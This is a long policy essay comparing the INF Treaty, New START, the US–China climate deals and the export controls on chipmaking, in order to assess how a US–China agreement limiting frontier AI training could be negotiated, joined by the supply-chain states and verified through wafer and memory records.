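While the United States and Russia kept no missiles of this kind, China built a large force of them. Admiral Harry Harris, then the American commander in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that China had more than 2,000 land-based ballistic and cruise missiles, about 95% of which would have violated the treaty if China had been a party. These missiles could reach Taiwan and Japan, and some could reach the American bases on Guam. The United States could threaten targets in China from ships and aircraft, but had no comparable missiles on land.

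Russia complained about the treaty first. In October 2007 Vladimir Putin said that it should become "global in scope", and his government warned that Russia might leave if neighbours such as China could still have the missiles (Boese, *U.S., Russia Swap Arms Ideas*). On 25 October Russia and the United States presented a joint appeal at the United Nations. They noted that the treaty restricts "only a few states, primarily Russia and the United States", and called on all interested countries to discuss renouncing the missiles and destroying any they have (U.S. State Department, *Joint U.S.-Russian Statement*, 2007). Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, took an outline of a global treaty to the Conference on Disarmament in February 2008, but the members never negotiated it.

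The appeal had little chance because other countries would have lost far more under the ban than the United States and Russia, which still had long-range missiles, submarines and bombers. China, India, Pakistan and Iran relied on land-based medium-range missiles, and the two powers offered them nothing in return for giving these up.

China would probably have refused to join in 1987 too. It had far fewer of the missiles the treaty banned, so it might have resisted less, but those missiles were then its main means of striking Moscow.

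### The 9M729

Russia began developing the 9M729, a missile banned by the INF Treaty, probably by the mid-2000s. In 2018 the US Director of National Intelligence, Daniel Coats, described how Russia had hidden the violation. It first fired the missile from a fixed launcher to a range well over 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for a weapon intended for ships or aircraft. It then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to a range under 500 kilometres. Each test could look legal, but together they helped Russia develop a mobile land-based missile with a banned range. An AI developer could try something similar by splitting a large training run into several smaller ones, each below an AI treaty's threshold.

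The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so the United States depended on its own intelligence. It raised concerns about the 9M729 missile with Moscow in 2013, publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in July 2014, and believed by early 2017 that Russia had deployed the missile. Russia denied that the missile could fly as far as 500 kilometres, and complained that American launchers in Romania, built for missile defence, could fire cruise missiles. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's canister to foreign officers and the press. American officials stayed away because nobody can tell a missile's range from its canister, and they demanded that Russia destroy the weapon.

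### Whether Russia or China ended it

Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would leave the INF Treaty, citing Russia's violation and China's absence from the treaty. The United States gave formal notice on 2 February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

When the INF Treaty ended, the U.S. Defense Department gave Russia's deliberate violation as the only formal reason for leaving. The Obama administration had already found that the Russian missile violated the treaty, and NATO supported that finding. The United States had stayed in the treaty for years while China's missile force grew, so China's missiles had not been enough to make it leave.

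Russia's violation does not fully explain why Trump wanted to withdraw. His defence secretary, James Mattis, had said the violation gave Russia no "significant military advantage". John Bolton, his national security adviser by the time of the announcement, had argued in 2011 that the United States should leave the treaty if China would not join. The first deployment plans also pointed toward Asia. In June 2019 NATO said it did not intend to put new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe. On 3 August, a day after the treaty ended, Mattis's successor, Mark Esper, said he would like to place conventional missiles in Asia.

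Russia's violation is therefore probably why the treaty ended when it did, and China's growing missile force is a large part of why the Trump administration was willing to give up the treaty. China may also have influenced Russia, which was developing the 9M729 at about the time it began to complain about its neighbours. But Russia could have lawfully withdrawn on six months' notice instead of violating the treaty. The vice-chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff told Congress in 2017 that Russia had deployed the missile to threaten NATO, which suggests that its complaint about China was at least partly a pretext.

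### Empty seats in Vienna

The Trump administration next tried to bring China into talks on nuclear weapons of every range. On 22 June 2020 its envoy, Marshall Billingslea, met a Russian delegation in Vienna and published a photograph of empty seats with Chinese flags in front of them. China had already declined to come, and its officials objected to the use of the flags.

In July Fu Cong, the head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, said that China would gladly join the talks if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level. China then had between 200 and 320 warheads, depending on the estimate, and the United States had more than 5,000, so he was asking for a cut of about 95%. The Americans answered that China was expanding its arsenal quickly and in secret, so its present size was not a good reason to stay out of the talks. They were right about the expansion, as the Pentagon's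 estimate of China's arsenal has since roughly tripled.

Both positions were reasonable. Equal limits at the American level would have meant little to China, and a freeze at existing levels would have kept it far behind permanently. But if China stayed out until it had caught up, the United States and Russia would have to plan for a much larger Chinese force. Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, attributes the state of US–China nuclear relations more to widening gaps in how the two sides perceive each other than to deliberate design.

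Russia complicated the effort further by arguing that if China took part, Britain and France should too. The United States had made China's participation a condition for extending New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, but dropped that condition later in 2020. In February 2021 Joe Biden and Putin extended the treaty for five years, the only extension its terms allowed.

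### The end of New START

New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023 to discourage American aid to Ukraine but kept to the limits, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now*. In September 2025 Putin offered to respect them for another year if the United States did the same. Trump at first called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied. The Arms Control Association's *Trump on New START* (2026) quotes him as saying in an interview, "If it expires, it expires," and adding that a better agreement should probably include "a couple of other players".

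Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) names Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's nuclear build-up as the two main obstacles to an extension. The second obstacle is partly arithmetic. If the United States wanted as many warheads as Russia and China together, with Russia at 1,550 and China at 600, it would need 2,150, and Russia would then want 2,150 as well. An equal limit for the United States and Russia therefore can't satisfy the United States if it also wants to match China. Many arms control specialists reject the premise that the United States must match both, because deterrence requires enough weapons to survive an attack, however many the other side has. But the argument for matching both has support in Washington, and it gets stronger as China builds more warheads.

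No treaty has replaced New START. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Lavrov told the Russian parliament on 11 February that Russia would respect the old limits for as long as the United States did. The United States made no such promise, and Under Secretary of State for Arms Control Thomas DiNanno said it could deploy warheads it holds in reserve. He wanted a new agreement to cover all Russian nuclear weapons, including the short-range ones that New START left out, and to address China's growing stockpile. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, answered that his country would not join disarmament negotiations "at this stage" and that the two largest nuclear powers had to cut first. Trump had said in January that he would also make a deal with Russia alone. By December there were no negotiations, either with Russia alone or with Russia and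 China together, according to *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial by Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball.

### Three presidents in Shenzhen

Trump raised the idea of capping US, Russian and Chinese nuclear warheads with Xi in Beijing in May 2026 and said he had received a "very positive response", according to AP's *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026). On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen for about 80 minutes, the first meeting between the leaders of the three countries with the largest nuclear arsenals. The United States and Russia each have more than 5,000 warheads and China has more than 600, according to estimates in AP's *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026).

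Their joint declaration has four points, printed in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The first three concern reform of the United Nations, oil products and the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. This point sets no limit on weapons and no date for the dialogue. The declaration does not mention AI. The leaders also discussed Ukraine, the Middle East, the Korean peninsula and the law of the sea, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

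Gideon Rachman wrote in The Straits Times five days later that "nothing of significance was agreed." Kimball was nearly as critical. He pointed out that the same three countries, with Britain and France, had made a stronger statement in 2022 that included the goal of a world without nuclear weapons, and that the five have held regular nuclear talks since 2010 without tangible results. The day before the summit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) had set a lower standard, under which a commitment to start dialogues would be significant if it came with clear directives to carry them out. The leaders made the commitment but published no directives.

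Rachman is right about the text, but China may have moved slightly. In 2020 it refused to join talks with the United States and Russia, and it has now agreed to a three-way dialogue, although about risks rather than numbers of weapons. Xi's published remarks also left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts. On the morning of the summit, Trump told Fox News that China had said it would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons.

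If Trump's account is accurate, China has gone from demanding equality to offering specific terms. Those terms may also be easier to meet than they sound. About 1,500 of the roughly 5,000 American warheads are retired and waiting to be dismantled, so if those counted, the United States would have to give up only about 500 from its active stockpile. Trump called reductions "a hard thing", and China has not confirmed the offer.

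### Whether China would refuse a freeze on AI

China could make a similar argument about AI. The United States has about eight times as many warheads as China, and its lead in AI computing power is close to that. Beijing could again say that the leader should cut first and that a freeze would make China's inferiority permanent.

But China's nuclear arsenal is growing while the American one is not, so a freeze now would deny China gains it can expect within a few years. The American lead in AI computing power, by contrast, has recently been widening. A country that is falling behind can benefit from a freeze if it also stops the leader. But China's best models are much closer to the American ones than one would expect from its chips, and its leaders may think they can catch up as China makes more of its own chips. Whether they would accept a freeze may depend on whether they expect to catch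 up or fall further behind.

Being behind in nuclear weapons is also safer than being behind in AI. A few hundred warheads can deter an attack by thousands if enough of them survive it, so China can stay out of arms control at little risk. Nobody has found an equivalent deterrent for AI. If superintelligence gave its first owner a decisive advantage, a country nine months behind might be unable to defend itself, and if its developers lost control of it, China would be in danger wherever that happened. A Chinese government that believed in either danger would have a stronger reason to limit AI than it has ever had to limit warheads, but one that saw AI mainly as a source of economic growth would probably answer as Fu Cong did.

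The form of the limit would also matter. A ban on training runs above a given size, such as the one in the MIRI draft, would bring both countries down to the same level, which is close to what Fu asked for in 2020. American companies would give up more, because they train the larger models. But the United States would still have far more chips for running existing models. China might ask for compensation, such as cuts in the largest American clusters or access to American chips, and the MIRI draft partly provides this.

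Perry World House suggests that agreements about the use of AI in nuclear weapons may have better prospects than agreements on either subject alone. The Lima statement of 2024 supports this. But a rule about nuclear command does not stop any country from improving its position in AI, so China's acceptance of one is weak evidence that it would accept a limit on training.

If China did agree to such a limit, other countries could use its old argument against it. Like China in 2020, France or India would face two countries that were far ahead and wanted everyone to stop, and China could hardly call their objection unreasonable. The INF Treaty survived for 31 years without China, partly because missile forces take decades to build. An AI pause could last only a couple of years without other countries, by MIRI's estimate, so the US and China would have to make their offer to them at the outset,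 before more of them have developers the size of Mistral.

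## The US–China climate deals before Paris and Kigali

The United States and China have made deals on climate change, although China has never agreed with the United States to limit its missiles. In 2013 the two countries promised to phase down a group of refrigerant gases, and in 2014 they announced national emissions targets together. Nearly every country then joined the Paris Agreement of 2015, and most have ratified the Kigali Amendment of 2016. An earlier attempt went badly in Copenhagen in 2009, when a small group of leaders brought a finished text to a conference of more than 190 countries, which refused to adopt it.

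### Copenhagen, 2009

The UN climate convention of 1992 divided countries into developed and developing ones, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets only for the developed countries. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that bound only developed countries, and the United States never ratified Kyoto. The Copenhagen conference of 2009 was supposed to produce a successor to Kyoto. China was by then the world's largest emitter, and it wanted to keep the division between developed and developing countries.

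By the evening before the last day, delegates had agreed on almost nothing. The Danish hosts gathered about thirty leaders and ministers from every region to write a short text. On the final afternoon, Barack Obama went looking for the Chinese premier, Wen Jiabao, and found him meeting the leaders of India, Brazil and South Africa. Todd Stern, then the chief American climate negotiator, describes the scene in *Todd Stern* (2019), an episode of the U.S.-China Dialogue Podcast. Obama walked in unannounced, and within an hour the five had settled the main dispute, which was over who would check developing countries' reports on their emissions. China accepted "international consultations and analysis" and agreed to submit its pledge to the UN.

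Obama announced the deal, the Copenhagen Accord, before most delegations had seen it. The closing session opened at three in the morning, and the Danish prime minister gave delegates an hour to decide. Tuvalu, Venezuela, Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua and Sudan objected, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009). Tuvalu thought the text was too weak and that it was disrespectful to announce a deal before the conference had considered it. Because the conference worked by consensus, these six countries could block the text. After a night of argument, the delegates "took note" of it instead of adopting it, and let countries that supported it add their names.

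The Accord had support from outside the five countries, so it is only partly true that they tried to impose it on everyone else. Grenada spoke for small islands, Lesotho for the poorest countries and Algeria for Africa, and all three supported it. *The Copenhagen Climate Change Accord* (Bodansky, 2010) reports that within two months more than ninety countries, with over 80% of the world's emissions, had sent in their plans or asked to be associated with it. China, India, Brazil and South Africa sent plans but did not at first expressly endorse the text they had helped to write. A year later, in Cancún, the conference adopted most of the Accord's content over Bolivia's objection.

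Because of how the leaders handled the text, the Accord went a year without legal standing. Its weak content had more to do with the United States and China, the two largest emitters. A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center attributes the result partly to their failure to agree on the basic design of a climate treaty. They had tried to settle in an afternoon questions that they later spent years working out.

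### Sunnylands and Kigali

Manufacturers introduced hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) in refrigerators and air conditioners to replace chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2009 Micronesia and Mauritius proposed cutting them under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, and the United States, Canada and Mexico soon made a similar proposal. India and China, the largest producer of HFCs, objected that gases harmless to ozone did not belong in an ozone treaty.

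China changed its position on HFCs when Obama and Xi Jinping met at the Sunnylands estate in California in June 2013 (Hart, 2013, *China's Shifting Stance on Hydrofluorocarbons*). They agreed to work with other countries to phase HFCs down through the Montreal Protocol. According to the White House's *United States and China Agree to Work Together on Phase Down of HFCs* (2013), a global phase-down could avoid the equivalent of about 90 billion tons of carbon dioxide by 2050. This is nearly two years of the world's emissions. In September, the two presidents agreed to open a formal negotiating group on costs, financial support and a possible amendment.

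India and several Gulf states still held up the formal group until November 2015, partly because they doubted that the substitutes would work in very hot climates. They won a slower schedule at Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016. Most rich countries had to start cutting HFCs in 2019. China and most developing countries had to freeze their use of HFCs in 2024, while India, Pakistan, Iran and the Gulf states have until 2028. All of them must eventually cut by 80 to 85%, and the protocol's existing fund helps poorer countries pay.

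These limits are binding, and governments negotiated them together. The two presidents had settled only which treaty to use and that China would take part.

### The announcement of November 2014

Early in 2014 someone on Stern's staff suggested that the United States and China announce their targets for the coming Paris conference together. John Kerry, the secretary of state, took the idea to Beijing in February. The two governments negotiated for nine months without a leak. Each had to consider the other's target respectable before its president would agree to a joint announcement.

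On 12 November, in Beijing, Obama promised to cut American emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025. Xi promised that China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030, or earlier if possible, and that about 20% of its energy would come from sources other than fossil fuels by 2030. The White House said the two countries together produced more than a third of the world's greenhouse gases. Mitch McConnell, who was about to become Senate majority leader, complained that China would not have to do anything for sixteen years.

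The *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014) also contained wording meant for the Paris text. It kept the existing principle that countries' duties differ according to their responsibilities and capabilities, but added the phrase "in light of different national circumstances". The addition let rich countries argue that China's duties should grow with its economy, while China kept the principle that rich countries should do more. UN negotiators used the phrase in Lima a month later and again in the Paris Agreement, so the US and China largely wrote the terms on the question that had divided them most.

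| | Copenhagen, 2009 | HFCs, 2013–2016 | Paris, 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the United States and China settled first | The last disputed lines of a text, with three other countries | Which treaty to use | Their own targets, and a phrase on how duties differ |
| What other countries could still change | Almost nothing | The cuts, the dates and the money | Most of the agreement |
| Who set each country's limit | Each country | All countries together | Each country |
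| Result | The conference "took note" | Binding amendment, in force since 2019 | Agreement adopted by consensus |

Timing and openness probably helped Paris succeed where Copenhagen had failed. Self-chosen targets cannot explain the difference, because the Copenhagen Accord had them too. The United States and China had settled their quarrel a year before Paris, and other countries still had something to negotiate. Small island states wanted to limit warming to 1.5°C. In Copenhagen they had obtained only a promise to consider that limit later, but in Paris they got it into the agreement's aims, as a limit that countries would pursue "efforts" to meet. The French hosts also handled the last session better. Nicaragua wanted to object, as it had in Copenhagen, but the chairman declared the agreement adopted before calling on its delegate.

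### How much the announcement moved other countries

By the time the Paris conference opened, 151 countries had announced targets. Houser, Larsen and Greenstone (2023), in *Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges*, take this as a sign that the joint announcement worked. In 2015 the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, also credited it with getting countries to announce targets early.

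Houser and colleagues tried to measure the effect. They compared each country's pledge for 2030 with a forecast that the International Energy Agency happened to publish on the day of the announcement. The United States had pledged to emit 1,350 million tons less than forecast, and the rest of the world 5,256 million tons less. If *p* is the American pledge and *T* the world total, their "climate reciprocity ratio" is

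$$R = \frac{T-p}{p} = \frac{6606-1350}{1350} \approx 3.9.$$

Other countries therefore pledged 3.9 tons for every American ton. But the ratio measures the size of a country's pledge relative to everyone else's, not the country's influence. A country that pledged 1% of the total would have a ratio of 99. The American ratio also rises to between 7 and 11 for 2050, because the United States will by then have a smaller share of the world's emissions. The authors write that their estimates "cannot be considered causal".

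There is a good case that the Paris Agreement would have been reached without the US–China deal. In 2011 governments set a 2015 deadline for an agreement covering all countries, and in Warsaw in 2013 they agreed to submit targets well before the conference. The European Union adopted its target in October 2014, nearly three weeks before Obama and Xi announced theirs. Only about half a dozen parties, counting the EU as one, had submitted targets by the end of March 2015, and most waited until shortly before the UN's cut-off on 1 October. This timing suggests that governments were responding to the deadline more than to the US–China announcement.

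However, the 2015 conference could have ended like the one in Copenhagen in 2009. *Paris Agreement on Climate Change* argues that the United States spent the years after Copenhagen building support for voluntary pledges by forming a small leading group that included China. Without this effort, the old dispute over developing countries' obligations could have made the talks fail again. The announcement probably did little to get other countries to submit targets, but much more to make possible an agreement that both powers could join.

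Its effect on ratification is easier to show. The Paris Agreement would enter into force once 55 parties with 55% of the world's emissions had joined. By early September 2016, 24 parties with about 1% of emissions had joined. On 3 September, in Hangzhou, Obama and Xi together handed their ratification documents to the UN Secretary-General, which added another 38% of emissions. India and the EU followed within five weeks, and the agreement entered into force on 4 November, less than eleven months after its adoption. Without the US and China, the other countries could have reached 55% only if Russia had joined, and Russia waited until 2019.

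### Whether the method would work for AI

Warming depends on the sum of all countries' emissions, so if one country pledges nothing, the others' cuts still help. Governments can also raise weak pledges later. By contrast, the danger from superintelligence depends on the most advanced developer anywhere, so a single capable holdout could defeat a limit on training.

Self-chosen limits would also tend to be weak. Houser and colleagues could quantify the first Paris pledges of 77 countries, and 20 of those pledges required no cut below forecast emissions. Several governments had measured their pledges against unusually high forecasts of their own. A government could similarly pledge to cap AI training runs at a size larger than any its companies had planned.

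Pledges might still suit parts of an AI agreement where partial participation is useful, such as publishing test results or reporting incidents. They would also be enough for countries with no prospect of building frontier AI. For a ban on training, Kigali is the better precedent because it has binding limits and few producers to monitor, and it gave latecomers more time rather than an exemption. But HFC makers had substitutes to sell, while nobody has a substitute for a more capable AI model. Extra time would also be dangerous if a country could use it to train models above the limit.

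The pace of the climate deals is mildly encouraging. The Paris Agreement took effect just under two years after the Beijing announcement, roughly as long as MIRI expects a joint American and Chinese pause on AI to last. But the UN had been working on such an agreement since 2007, and nobody has done the equivalent work on AI. A halt to frontier training would also begin at once, whereas neither country had to stop anything when it announced its climate target. As McConnell's complaint suggests, that may be one reason China could agree.

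### When a founder leaves

Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. A country could give notice only after the agreement had been in force for three years, and then had to wait another year to leave. The United States therefore left on 4 November 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost. Joe Biden rejoined in February 2021. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the second exit took effect a year later. The United States is the only country to have left the agreement (Schonhardt 2026, *So long, Paris*).

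Obama joined the Paris Agreement without asking the Senate, but the Senate's consent would not necessarily have made American membership last longer. The Senate approved the 1992 climate convention, and Trump is leaving that as well. The exit takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' official notice, *United States of America* (2026). American ratification of an AI treaty would therefore give China only a weak guarantee that the United States would stay in it beyond the next presidential election.

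The Paris Agreement has survived because other countries can pursue their targets without the United States. China announced a new target in September 2025, eight months after Trump's second notice of withdrawal. China also sells much of the world's solar panels and batteries, so it gains from other countries' climate policies regardless of US policy. The American withdrawal has still done some harm, though it is limited. The UN Environment Programme now expects about 0.1°C more warming than it did a year earlier and attributes the change to the withdrawal, according to Naharnet's *US is a big reason for world losing ground* (2026). In November 2026, countries failed to agree on a planned "pact" at the first UN climate summit since the exit, as Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports, though this alone does not show that the American absence caused the failure.

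An AI limit would probably not survive in the same way, because China would have little reason to hold back its developers while American ones went ahead. A three-year rule like the one in the Paris Agreement would not solve this. That rule kept the United States in the agreement during Trump's first term, but it did not make his government pursue the American emissions target.

A founder that stayed and obstructed could do even more harm than one that left. Just Security, a law and policy journal, suggests that many governments may be relieved that the Trump administration no longer takes part in the climate talks. In the MIRI draft, a founder that had given notice of withdrawal would apparently keep its council seat and its veto over inspections until it left.

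## The countries that make AI chips, and when they would have to join

The Kigali Amendment could set binding limits partly because few countries made HFCs. Even fewer make advanced AI chips, and the most important of them are outside the United States and China. American companies design most of the chips, but companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands supply the factories, the memory and the most specialised machines. A US–China treaty that limited AI by counting chips would depend on these countries from its first day.

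### Who controls each step

A chip factory coats a silicon disc, called a wafer, with a light-sensitive liquid called photoresist. A lithography machine projects part of the circuit pattern onto the wafer, and other machines etch the pattern and add new material. The factory repeats this cycle dozens of times. A packaging plant then mounts each processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data fast enough to keep the processor working.

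| Step | Country | Main companies | Rough share of world sales, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photoresist for advanced chips | Japan | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu | 90% |
| Machines that coat and develop wafers | Japan | Tokyo Electron | 90% |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, for the finest patterns | Netherlands | ASML | 100% |
| Immersion lithography, the previous generation | Netherlands | ASML | over 90% |
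| Contract manufacturing, all chips | Taiwan | TSMC | 70% |
| Contract manufacturing, most advanced chips | Taiwan | TSMC | 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | SK Hynix, Samsung | 80% |

The four are less independent than these shares suggest. American companies lead in etching wafers, depositing material on them and inspecting them. ASML's EUV machines contain a light source from San Diego and mirrors from Germany. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, has said the know-how behind a chip, the machine that makes it and the port it ships from may all be in different countries, according to InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026).

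### Why two governments could not count the chips alone

The United States could ask Nvidia how many chips it has sold, but China would then have to take an American company's word for it. Factory records in Taiwan and South Korea offer a check that neither power controls. If a factory processes *W* wafers with room for *d* processors each, and a fraction *y* of these work, while memory makers deliver *S* stacks for a chip that needs *s* of them, the number of finished chips *N* cannot exceed either of two totals:

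$$N \le \min\left(W d y,\ \frac{S}{s}\right).$$

A wafer holds about 60 of the processors used in Nvidia's H100, and each H100 needs five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Suppose TSMC reported 10,000 wafers and 80% of the processors worked, enough for 480,000 chips. If the memory companies had delivered three million stacks in the same period, enough for 600,000 chips, inspectors would have to ask about the other 120,000. They would need both sets of records to notice the difference. Those 120,000 chips could fill 7,500 clusters of sixteen, the largest size that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. There might be an innocent explanation, since packaging plants ruin some memory and companies stockpile it. The comparison also wouldn't work for the AI chips that use no HBM.

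Inspectors would also need to know who the customers were. In 2024 TSMC discovered that processors it had made for a Chinese design company, Sophgo, matched those in Huawei's AI chips. Outside estimates put the number of these processors at two to three million. Even an accurate wafer count would not have shown that the chips were going to a company that American rules barred TSMC from supplying.

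China makes some AI chips in its own factories, which inspectors would have to visit. Dutch and Japanese records would also help, because ASML and Tokyo Electron know which machines they have delivered to China and which they still service. Inspectors could use this information to roughly estimate the most the factories can produce.

The two governments could check some things without other countries' help. Satellites can find the largest data centres, and each government could let the other's inspectors in. The US also has records of its legal sales to China. A January 2026 rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security requires an independent laboratory to examine every shipment of the advanced chips it covers before export, and applicants to list certain remote users, including Chinese ones. These checks might be enough for a treaty that capped only giant data centres,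 but not for one as strict as MIRI's, because the chips smuggled into China never appeared in such records.

### How Japan and the Netherlands came to join American controls

On 7 October 2022, the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips, and of equipment for making advanced chips, to China. It also barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip factories unless they had a licence. Two American equipment makers, Applied Materials and Lam Research, each expected to lose at least $2 billion in sales the following year. If Japanese and Dutch companies took over those sales, the controls would hurt American firms without slowing China much.

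The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in Washington on 27 January 2023 but published no text. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment on 23 July, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced immersion machines on 1 September. Neither country named China in its rules. The Dutch government had kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019.

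Because the terms remain secret, the reasons the Netherlands and Japan agreed must partly be inferred. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament in March 2023 that advanced chips could serve military ends, and that the Netherlands wanted to avoid strategic dependence and keep its technological lead. Japan had an obvious security interest in limiting China's military. Both governments also knew the United States could apply its own export law to foreign machines containing American technology. In December 2024 Washington exempted Japan, the Netherlands and some thirty other countries from a new rule of this kind, but not South Korea or Taiwan. Having national controls was therefore a way for the Dutch and Japanese governments to keep American officials from making decisions about their exports.

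In October 2023, six weeks after the Dutch export rules took effect, the United States restricted sales of some older ASML machines that the Dutch had chosen not to restrict. The Dutch government took over the licensing of those machines a year later. A country in the chip supply chain that joined an AI treaty might reasonably fear that its decisions would be overridden in the same way, especially if the United States and China could amend the treaty by themselves.

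The companies lost less than they had feared, at least at first. China's share of ASML's sales rose from about 14% in 2022 to 36% in 2024, because Chinese factories rushed to buy the machines that the rules still allowed. China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales also rose above 40%. The longer-term losses are harder to measure, since the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a strong reason to buy from Chinese suppliers. China also answered with its own controls three days after the Dutch published their rules, when it announced that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium. China is the main producer of both metals, which are used in electronics.

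An AI treaty would require more of these states than the export controls, under which they refused some sales to China. If the treaty halted frontier training, they would also lose much of their business with American buyers, and they would have to let inspectors examine their factories' records. But China would have less reason to punish them for complying, because it would be a party to the treaty.

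### Pax Silica and the November pact

The United States has since gathered many of its suppliers into Pax Silica, an initiative it launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI. On 15 November 2026, four days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which draws on the State Department's release, reports that the declaration concerns "super intelligence" supply chains. The administration uses that term broadly to mean AI in general.

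The signatories agreed on a common way to identify technologies and infrastructure that need protection, from manufacturing know-how to ports and power networks. They proposed five working groups, including one on supply-chain cooperation, and called for stronger enforcement of national rules against theft and illicit transfer. The declaration sets no limits on anyone's AI. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), it also doesn't name China or specify how governments will carry out these measures.

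The Netherlands and Taiwan, which dominate lithography and chip fabrication, were not among the ten signatories. Helberg said the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission would sign a week later, InternetUA reported. Ten days after the ceremony, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) still referred to the United States and nine participants.

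In August, as part of Pax Silica, the State Department invited bids for a system to verify cargo cryptographically, starting in Panama, with up to $50 million for each award. Treaty inspectors could use a similar system to follow AI chips from the packaging plant to the data centre. But by mid-November Bureaucracy Times had found no confirmed recipient of an award.

China objected at once. Asked about the pact on 16 November, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and opposed "exclusive groupings" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026*, 2026). Science and Technology Daily, a state newspaper, more bluntly accused the signatories of blockading the AI supply chain. The complaint is self-interested, since China restricts exports of its own minerals and AI technology, but it matters for verification. If the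 governments that help Washington withhold chips from China also supply the treaty's chip records, Beijing will want a way to check those records for itself.

### The rule of 19 November

The United States announced new chip controls on the day its partners signed the declaration, and the controls took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. BIS (2026) says they are meant to stop Chinese and other restricted customers from using data centres in third countries to rent computing power that they cannot lawfully import.

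A US rule now requires data centres anywhere to have a licence to use advanced American chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned. It narrows the gap that Sophgo's orders had exposed by giving chip factories and packaging plants fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer falls outside the controls.

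Singapore had just signed the San Francisco Declaration, but the new licences still applied to it. Other partners have also had reason to wonder what they gain from cooperating. After the Beijing summit in May, the US Commerce Department reportedly cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to about ten Chinese companies. ORF Middle East, a research institute, argues that governments that had aligned with American controls could fairly ask what they got in return for their concessions. It was referring to India, the Gulf states and South-East Asia, but ASML's shareholders could ask the same question.

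The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting of the rule, and the Treasury also leads the AI talks with China. This may help later, because the officials who could offer Beijing easier access to chips in exchange for a limit on training are already in the talks.

### How far China can manage without them

China is becoming less dependent on foreign chips. ORF Middle East reports that Huawei has won a meaningful share of the Chinese market and that developers such as DeepSeek are moving to domestic chips. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were building their own technology, though he thought they were "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne).

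Epoch AI's low forecast for Huawei's output supports Bessent's view on quantity. China's best factories still make their most advanced chips with ASML's immersion machines, exposing each layer several times to get finer patterns, which is slow and wastes more chips. In December 2025, Reuters reported that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. It produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip, which the government aimed to achieve in 2028.

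If that machine succeeds, the Netherlands and Japan will lose much of their leverage over China but keep it over the United States, whose chips would still come from Taiwan. Beijing might then see a limit enforced through the supply chain as favourable to China, and Washington might resist it for that reason. A treaty that relies on these countries to restrain both powers equally would be easier to make before the machine succeeds.

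### Joining before, with or after the two powers

If the supply-chain states committed themselves before the United States and China signed anything, they could test their record-keeping in advance and, by acting together, press both powers to accept a limit. South Korea could insist on secure American licences for its factories in China, where SK Hynix makes about 40% of its ordinary memory chips. The Dutch could demand that Washington stop applying American law to ASML. But each state would be making sacrifices for a treaty that might never exist, and China could single one out for punishment. When the Dutch government took control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia in autumn 2025, China stopped exports from Nexperia's main packaging plant. Carmakers were short of parts within weeks, and the Dutch suspended the control order in November. An early commitment made through Pax Silica,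 the obvious group for it, would not suit China.

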